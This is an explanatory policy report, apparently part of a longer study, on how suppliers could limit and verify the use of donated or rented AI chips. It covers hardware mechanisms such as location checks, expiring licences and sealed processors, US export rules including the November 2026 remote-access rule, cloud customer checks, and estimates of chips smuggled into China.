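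An agreement that limits training FLOP would have to state whether generating text for training counts toward the limit. Excluding it could let a recipient leave most of a run's compute out of its total, but counting it would require the supplier to know what happened to the text afterwards. For example, the research centre might have a model write a million practice sentences in a local language, which is only inference at the time, and train a speech model on them a month later.

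## Prototypes of limits built into the chips

A supplier that delivers chips to a research centre cannot trust the readings it gets back, because the centre's staff control the software that produces them. Some engineers therefore want to build the conditions of a grant into the hardware. The centre's 1,000 H100s might then provide verifiable evidence of their location, stop working when a licence expired, or be unable to join a larger cluster.

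Most of these limits are still designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts twenty ways of controlling compute into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" systems already work, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new research, "requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" ideas are only concepts. The table gives the paper's ratings for limits on delivered chips, with the closest equivalent already in use.

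| Limit | Rating, April 2026 | Nearest thing in use |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay, in software | Near-term | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| Location check hardened against tampering | Requires R&D | None |
| Licence that expires unless renewed | Requires R&D | Paid unlocking of features on Intel processors |
| Limit on links between chips, built into the chip | Speculative | None |
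| Trustworthy count of operations | Requires R&D | Debugging counters on the H100 |
| Proof of facts about a hidden job | Requires R&D | Confidential computing on the H100 |
| Sealed processor that enforces agreed rules | Requires R&D | None |

None of these prototypes has the top rating. The controls that have it, such as export bans, inspections and a cloud provider's power to suspend an account, all work from outside the chip.

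### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location checks are the closest to general use. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored inside it, and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

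distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away, or 200 km if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is about a third slower. A chip 3,000 km away could not reply in under 20 milliseconds by any route. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. Replies to several landmarks narrow down where the chip could be.

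The estimate is rough because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for compulsory location checks, puts it at about 50 miles. Either would show that the centre's chips had not gone to another continent, but not that they were still in the building. It might not even show which country they were in, since some cities, such as Togo's capital, Lomé, lie on a border.

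The method is cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen landmarks, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version looked feasible in the near future. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, whose team compared signal delay with satellite positioning, video inspections and several other methods. Only signal delay and physical inspection met the team's standards for accuracy and security. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did.

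An owner with physical access to the chip would try to extract its private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem, because anyone who had the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware, which would leave no key to steal. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. These tests show that individual chips can be distinguished, but not how often the method would confuse two chips among a million, or whether a determined owner could imitate a fingerprint.

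The owner could also let the chips stop communicating, but a theft, a power cut or a broken undersea cable could have the same effect. The supplier would have to decide how long to wait before sending someone to check, and a month would be too long under a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

Even a correct location reveals little about who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

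Nvidia already has a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool estimates location from server readings and signal delay. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the tool if they are outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre chips.

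The announcement gave no starting date and no penalty for refusing. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. The requirement applies to cloud companies, so it would not cover a research centre that runs its own machine. Fleet Intelligence shows that location software can run on a large number of chips whose owners cooperate. It is unknown how well it would work against owners who want to deceive it, and Nvidia has declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling.

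### Licences that run out

An expiring licence would stop the chip without anyone visiting the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip cannot work without, and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority returns a licence, which is a signed message containing that number. The block checks the signature against a key fixed in its circuits. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip stops giving usable results.

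Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The main defence is that an owner would have to disable a great many blocks. But the blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface, with no single casing to protect them.

RAND researchers have described a milder version that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. The centre's 1,000 chips would then do the work of ten, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about eight years.

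The length of the licence matters as much as the circuitry. At 40 per cent utilisation, a one-month licence would let the centre complete a run of 10^24 FLOP before it expired. A one-week licence would allow about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the same run would need five licences. Even with weekly licences, the supplier would need some reason to withhold the next one, and the allowance does not distinguish between computation used for rainfall models and computation used for chatbots.

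No working prototype of such a licence exists. Intel sells server processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later, which shows that a manufacturer can control a chip's functions after the sale. But Intel has to protect that system only against customers trying to avoid payment, whereas the supplier might have to protect its licence against a government laboratory.

Nvidia opposes remote off switches. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states would find and exploit them. He made an exception for software that owners know about and control, which describes Fleet Intelligence better than a compulsory licence. His worry is reasonable, because anyone who stole the authority's signing key could keep smuggled chips running for years, and an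 attacker who blocked renewals could shut down every licensed hospital system at once. Customers are also wary. A few days before Reber wrote, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market.

### Chips that are slow at training

A simpler approach could be to limit a chip's arithmetic speed, as Nvidia did with the H20 to comply with American export limits. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but slightly faster memory. It writes text well, because that depends mostly on memory, but it is slow at training, which depends mostly on arithmetic. At the same utilisation, 1,000 H20s would need about six and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 H100s would need 29 days.

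The slowdown would hardly affect the centre's ordinary work, since a six-minute fine-tuning job would take forty minutes. The supplier could not cut the centre off by withholding a renewal, and the chip would not need a way to detect what its owner was using it for. But the supplier would have to measure the grant in chips rather than H100-equivalents, because 1,000 H100-equivalents of H20s would be nearly 7,000 chips, which could train as fast as the H100s and generate text far faster. Reinforcement learning would also slow down less than other training, because so much of it consists of generating text.

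*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inference-only chips among the projects that need an early start. These chips are hard to design because training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. A manufacturer could permanently build one model's weights into the circuits, but the centre could not then adapt the model to a local language.

Another option is a chip that detects a particular kind of work and slows it down. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards for video games, Nvidia launched one that halved its own speed when it detected mining for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within a month, Nvidia had accidentally published a test driver (the software that operates the card) that removed the limit. By May 2022, independent programmers had restored full mining speed on most of the affected cards. The limit worked as designed,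 but many of the cards' owners had a financial reason to defeat it, and testing a prototype in a laboratory would not have shown how long it would last against them.

### Limits on linking chips

A limit on traffic between groups of chips would be harder to defeat if it were built into the chips than if it relied on the network cables, which the owner could rearrange. Under a RAND proposal called "Fixed Set", chips would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed list of other chips. American officials once asked for comments on limiting traffic outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second.

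Suppose each group is one of the centre's eight-chip servers, and the centre wants to train a model with 100 billion weights. In 16-bit numbers, the corrections from one training cycle total 200 gigabytes. If each chip could send 1 gigabyte a second, the server would need 25 seconds to send them. A large cluster normally combines its corrections about once a second, so training across servers would be very slow by comparison. But the newer algorithms that Kryś and colleagues describe can cut this traffic by a factor of up to 500, which could shorten the transfer to 0.05 seconds.

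The limit could do more damage to permitted work. A detailed rainfall model, for example, divides the map among many chips, which constantly exchange results along the borders between their sections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training while leaving room for such work, and rates the chip-level version as speculative.

### Signed usage records

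A chip might instead keep a record that its owner cannot alter. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. However, Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware (its built-in software). Even tamper-proof counters would record only totals.

Yonadav Shavit has proposed a more informative record. The firmware would regularly copy the weights in the chip's memory and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. It would store the hash or send it to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors would choose some chips at random, ask the owner for the full training record behind those chips' hashes, and rerun parts of it, as in compute accounting. If the results did not match the hashes, the owner's record would be false.

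Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the centre secretly used 100 of its 1,000 chips for a forbidden run, which would take about nine and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the inspectors picked 30 chips at random, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 100. The check works only if the firmware keeps accurate records and the owner cannot invent a harmless training record that fits the hashes. Shavit leaves a secure and efficient way to check these records to future work.

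*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording all of a cluster's traffic in a form that the operator cannot tamper with. The record would provide raw evidence of how much compute the cluster used and for what. The paper does not address which jobs to allow or the problem of undeclared chips. Even a perfect record of the centre's machine would not reveal the use of chips at another site.

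### Proving facts about a hidden job

Confidential computing relies on a protected area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. On the H100, this environment is based on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature. It then produces an attestation, a signed report on its state, which a separate processor checks before anyone sends data to the chip.

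The technique that hides patients' recordings from a host could also help a supplier check a job without seeing the data. Both sides could agree on a fine-tuning program that stops at 10^22 FLOP and reports only the total. The centre would run it inside the protected area, and the supplier would receive the total and a signed statement that this exact program ran. The supplier could then verify the size of the job, but not whether the recordings came from a clinic or a police wiretap. A centre that writes new programs every week would also have to get each one approved.

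Such proofs are not ready for large jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Heim and colleagues' view that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data, although the technology is getting closer. It also reports that the H100's protection does not cover jobs that run on several chips, as most of the centre's jobs would. Nvidia promised wider support in later chips and advertises Blackwell as encrypting the links between chips.

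Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX protected areas since the company introduced them in 2015. In October 2025, a team led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a current server could extract the keys that sign its attestations, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, the team could forge attestations that also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD, whose processors the team attacked, replied that they do not design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

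Under both forms of sharing, whoever physically holds the chips could use such an attack. A host could use it to read the centre's patient records. If the chips were in the centre's own building, the centre could use it to forge its proofs to the supplier.

### Sealing the whole chip

The design by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025) for flexible guarantees combines most of these functions and puts more emphasis on resisting physical attack. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a "guarantee processor", a security processor sealed in with the chip. It can enforce the agreed rules, count operations and record hashes of the training data. By accounting for all the chip's time, it could also prove that the chip had not done a particular kind of work. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its keys and could blow microscopic fuses to disable the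 chip permanently.

Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that one processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but that an owner who defeats it defeats the whole mechanism. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the processor.

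Estimates of how long this would take differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested in November 2024 that engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in under two years. An estimate cited in the April 2026 survey is that developing controls inside new chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of those chips to come into use. On that schedule, if work started now, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

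A prototype of the enclosure would show whether the sensors work, how much the processor slows the chip, and how often technicians destroy a chip by accident. A hired team of attackers could find some of its weaknesses. But the centre would have several years and 1,000 chips, so it could ruin fifty while learning how to open an enclosure without ruining the chip. Researchers took several years to find some of the flaws in SGX, even though they had no enclosure to defeat.

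The April 2026 survey therefore recommends a more modest standard. The hardware need not withstand every attack if an attack leaves marks that an inspector can find, much as the IAEA uses seals on nuclear material. An inspector might check the seals on the centre's 125 servers in a day or two. How often inspectors need to visit depends on the limit. An annual visit would be plenty for a ban at 10^26 FLOP, which the centre would need eight years to reach. If the ban were at 10^24 FLOP, the centre could break the seals after one visit and finish a forbidden run eleven months before the next.

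### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this mechanism could be software, hardware or a periodic on-site audit. Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can hide the evidence beforehand.

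The bill requires much less than licences or off switches. According to the Center for AI Safety, its text rules out any reading that would require a mechanism hindering a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The American chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account, which is based on conversations, not documents. Nvidia has not confirmed it.

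On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed to include it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and its final text was still to come.

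If the Act passes in its current form, the H100s delivered to the research centre would probably need a location check or regular audits, but the centre could still run any workload on them.

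## Cloud providers' checks on their customers in practice

Cloud providers already rent out far more AI chips than any sharing programme is likely to offer, and they control how the chips are used with contracts, passwords and account settings instead of special circuits. Their experience is the nearest thing to a field trial of hosted access. But until November 2026 American law hardly required them to check who their customers were, so most of that experience shows how hosted access works without mandatory checks.

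### How a provider would check a customer

Customer verification, often called know-your-customer or KYC, comes from banking. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to do roughly what banks do to catch money launderers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and several co-authors, goes further and gives providers four jobs: securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

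If the research centre applied for its 1,000 H100s under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would first ask for the centre's legal name, proof that it legally exists, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would then ask who controls the centre (in a company, anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership) and take each person's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would check the answers against government registries.

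The provider would also want to know where the customer really is. An address on a form is easy to invent, so Egan and Heim add technical signs, such as log-ins from a country of concern or large data transfers to or from one. These signs are weak evidence, because a researcher who logs in from a conference abroad would look suspicious, and a careful impostor could route everything through a rented server in the right country.

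Next, the centre would describe in general terms what it wants the chips for and name anyone it would pass computing time on to. The provider would compare the order with the description. Warning signs would include a request for far more compute than today's leading models need and money from an unclear source.

The provider would keep checking the centre after opening its account. It would review the centre again if the centre bought more compute than its project seemed to need, or appeared to be training a model on chips rented to run a finished translation model. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government and keep records of refusals as well as approvals.

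The early steps are the most dependable, but they have gaps. If a company has five equal owners, none holds more than 25 per cent, so the provider would have to work out who really runs it. Egan and Heim expected a new American register of company owners, due in January 2024, to make shell companies harder to use. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register. The customer's stated purpose remains the least dependable information in the file, since providers generally do not look at what their customers run.

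Egan and Heim would apply all this only to the largest customers. They suggest an initial threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, which the research centre's machine would need 20 months to reach. They expect most customers to be either far above the threshold or far below it. This is plausible for a threshold at the frontier, but such a threshold would leave the centre outside the scheme for most of its grant.

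Banking also shows how enforcement can affect both compliance and evasion. American banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce the duty for over a decade and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Evasion also rose sharply, as customers began splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

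### American rules before November 2026

For years, renting out a chip did not count as an export under American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, took this position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

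The US government first tried to make cloud providers check their customers because it was worried about hacking. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make providers verify the identity of people opening accounts. In January 2024, under President Biden, the department proposed a rule to do this for foreign customers. The rule would also require providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It was still a proposal in April 2026, when *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, called for it to take effect.

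The next attempt, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, known as the diffusion rule, rationed delivered chips by country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that a middle tier of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. A country could raise its cap to as much as double by adopting American chip controls, or avoid the cap by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. The research centre's grant would have used 2 per cent of a middle-tier country's basic allowance. The rule was never enforced, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

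A January 2026 rule on selling certain advanced chips to China imposes a narrower duty. It requires the Chinese recipient to run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Because the recipient holds the machines, the United States has to rely on a company under another government's authority to check honestly. A supplier that delivered chips to the research centre and left it to vet its own users would be in the same position.

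### What Chinese companies rented

Chinese companies were free to rent compute and did so extensively. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. In December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, these chips are equivalent to 37,500 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation they could perform nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, about as much as the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

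After the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, an American agency began mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much cloud compute serves Chinese companies. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute does, and none would say. It made its own estimate from known projects, using tender documents and other reports to set a range of possible sizes for each, and added a multiplier for projects that nobody has found. The largest source of uncertainty is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk then calculated the total many times, each time picking a random value from every range. The median result was about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

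This would be more than a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use in total. Nick Corvino, writing separately for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China's models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He admits that his method involves more guesswork and that both figures could be wrong. Even if the total is right, the estimate of the rented portion could be far off.

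King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts from the supply of American cloud compute and finds that if Chinese customers rent even a modest share of it, they could already be increasing China's AI compute by over 60 per cent. The estimate depends on an assumed share because providers do not disclose the true one. ChinaTalk's figures of roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China and a million outside imply a similar increase of about 57 per cent.

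By a rough calculation, the share could be modest. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If the five big American owners hold 71 per cent of that, as they did at the end of 2025, they have about 14 million. Renting out 8 per cent of those would be enough to add 60 per cent to the compute inside China.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report published in October, relays a South China Morning Post forecast that China's remote access would grow to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the change in US rules.

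ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large-scale training, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centres. This is hard to reconcile with the training that Carnegie describes, and ChinaTalk's reasoning is weak. The heavy data traffic in a training run is between chips in the same cluster, so a delay of a fraction of a second in reaching a researcher in Beijing has almost no effect. A better reason for caution is that the million chips are spread over many sites, and no single run could use them all.

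### Lawful rentals and failed checks

Carnegie stresses that these arrangements were neither secret nor illegal under American law at the time. Tencent's provider knew that its customer was Tencent. Such deals are evidence of how much customers will rent when the law allows it, but not of whether identity checks can keep out a prohibited customer.

Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account with A100 and H100 chips, which it obtained through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, according to 3dtested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. Amazon had no legal duty to find out whom Yunda was acting for, so this was not a failed check. But a check of the account holder alone would have missed the university. At $4 an hour for an H100, the money would have bought about 7,000 chip-hours, enough for 10^22 FLOP. That amount would matter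 under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, but hardly at all under a limit of 10^26.

A provider's checks fail when it screens for prohibited customers and one gets through. There is little public evidence of this, partly because there were so few checks to get past. The legality of some past rentals may still be disputed, however. In a rule introduced in November, the United States makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "contestable".

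### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, with public comments open for another 60 days. It regulates the export of chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are entities headquartered, or with an ultimate parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide each application on its merits.

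Under American export law, an exporter's liability depends on what it knows. Knowledge includes an awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. Under the rule, chip exporters and data centres should also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The diffusion rule's cap of 790,000,000 TPP was about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group, which works out to about 15,800 TPP each. The 12,000,000 limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 of the research centre's 125 servers. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers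 half as long has the same TPP, so the measure avoids the problem that Miotti's treaty has with 8-bit training.

The formula for training compute gives about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year for 760 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. These chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days but need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The limit is strict enough as a barrier to frontier training, but a customer in an embargoed country could stay under it and, within a year, complete a run nearly ten times the size that Scher and colleagues would ban.

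The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and then began to serve a Chinese company above the limit, whoever made the change, such as the owner or operator, would need a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those that don't obtain one would keep the chips they have, so the threat matters to operators that want to buy more.

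Early signs suggest that providers take the rule seriously. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also expects that Chinese companies may train models in China and run them abroad, which would make sense because inference divides easily among small sites that each stay under 760 H100s.

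Customers might divide training too. Data centres count as linked if their operator networks them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether officials might count them together, and whether to separate the machines that serve restricted customers. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies might stay under the limit at each one while having 3,500 in total. It could then try the methods Kryś and colleagues describe for training over ordinary internet links. Officials may have to clarify whether the customer's own connection would make the sites "linked".

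### Which developing states need a licence

The rule is aimed at China but applies to every country under an American arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 such countries, including Cuba, Libya and Sudan (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). In 2025 the list also included Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan. Some of the countries with the least compute of their own therefore face the same limit on rented chips as China.

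Exporters need a licence to deliver chips to many more places. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. It also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that in 2025 included Egypt, Pakistan and much of Central Asia. Shipments to American-owned companies in the five newly listed countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

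For a grant of 1,000 H100s to a local university, the requirements would be:

| University's country | Hosted in Germany | Delivered to the university |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Licence | Licence |
| Brazil | No licence | Licence |
| Kenya | No licence | No licence |

The Brazilian university could also use an American company's machine in Brazil, without anyone needing a licence to bring in the chips. American law thus gives many suppliers a reason to prefer hosting, regardless of how well either form can be supervised. A machine inside the United States would seem to fall outside the rule, even for a customer in Sudan, since nobody exports a chip.

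### Who and how much, but mostly not what

The limit depends on the customer's nationality and how much computing power it rents. The rule would cover a Chinese hospital that rented 800 H100s to read scans, but not one that rented 700 to train a chatbot. A Kenyan company could rent 10,000 and train any model on them.

The licence requirement has one exception based on content, for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. To rely on this exception, a provider would have to know what its customer was running. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs recommender systems and also trains language models. Its provider could ask it to declare which it was training, but could not confirm the answer from a power reading that showed only that training was under way.

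Nvidia has added its own limit, based only on nationality. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a quota under which 51 per cent of the business of Nvidia's overseas cloud partners must be non-Chinese. Under such a quota, a provider with 100,000 chips could still rent nearly half of them to Chinese customers, far more than the government's limit allows.

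### When the customer is a state

A state-run allocation would avoid some of the problems that commercial providers face. The supplier chooses the recipient, so it knows who the recipient is, and a public research centre has no hidden shareholders. Information about recipients would also be easier to share. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict competing providers from sharing information about customers who split their orders. An international body that ran the compute-sharing programme could keep a single list of all its grants.

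But identity checks would not catch a forbidden run that the centre's own government had ordered. Customer verification is mainly a defence against outsiders.

For that purpose, the supplier has to check who uses the centre's machine. The centre would itself be a small provider, serving partner universities, contractors and visiting researchers, and it could act as an intermediary, as Yunda did for Shenzhen University. The November rule covers indirect access, so a Kenyan centre that gave a Chinese partner access to most of its 1,000 H100s could need a licence, even though the original grant was unrestricted.

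With hosted access, the operator could require a separate account for each user, check each person before opening it, and notice if a doctoral student's account was suddenly used at all hours from another continent. It could not tell whether the student was using the account or had sold the password, though a second check at log-in, such as a physical security key, would make casual sharing harder. With delivered hardware, the centre would open the accounts and hold the log-in records. The supplier could ask for a list of users and send someone to compare it with the staff, but the centre would leave off any user it wanted to hide.

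Expected usage may be the most useful item in the file, because it can reveal a breach by the centre as well as by an outsider. Suppose the centre plans to run a rainfall forecast every night in March and several short fine-tuning jobs. A single job that occupied all 1,000 chips for a week would be far outside the plan, whoever had started it. The host could pause the job and ask for an explanation after two days, when it would have performed about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^24. The check would miss a large training run that a team had listed in its plan under another name, so someone with technical knowledge would have to review the plan first.

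The operator also needs a reason to carry out the checks. Foreign data centres that compete with American ones now risk losing their supply of chips if they ignore the rule. Banks had a similar incentive, and began to report after one of them had paid a penalty. The operator of a public programme faces no such pressure from competitors or suppliers unless the agreement creates an equivalent, for example by making the operator's next contract depend on an outside audit of its customer files.

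American licensing rules would also apply, whatever the agreement promised. If a group of states offered Sudan the use of 1,000 H100s in a German data centre, the offer would depend on a US licence, which Washington could refuse. To avoid this, the group could cut the grant to 750 H100s, host it in the United States, or negotiate a standing exemption before making the offer.

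## Cases and estimates of diverted chips

Chips can still be diverted after a supplier has obtained every licence and delivered them. The best public estimates are that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though courts have so far confirmed only a small part of that. Nearly all the evidence concerns companies that bought their chips, so it applies only partly to a research centre that receives them as aid.

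### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain outside China and then be sold or handed over to a user inside China, so Epoch estimated the total twice, once from evidence about chips leaving the supply chain and once from evidence about the Chinese market.

For the first estimate, Epoch listed twelve cases that prosecutors or journalists had described, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were faster than an H100. The smallest case involves a student with six chips. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power. One concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore (111,000).

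Epoch then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, for example, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but they specify only $510 million worth that reached China. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. It then increased the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

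The estimated total depends largely on this guess. Assuming 150,000 H100-equivalents of the listed chips reached China, the total would be about 190,000 if they were 80 per cent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they were 25 per cent, and 1.5 million if they were 10 per cent. Epoch's result from this evidence is similar, with a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

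The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Dealers are fairly easy to find, because selling these chips is legal in China and they need customers. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops, though their reporters spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It added about a fifth for chips that users obtained without a dealer. The median was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

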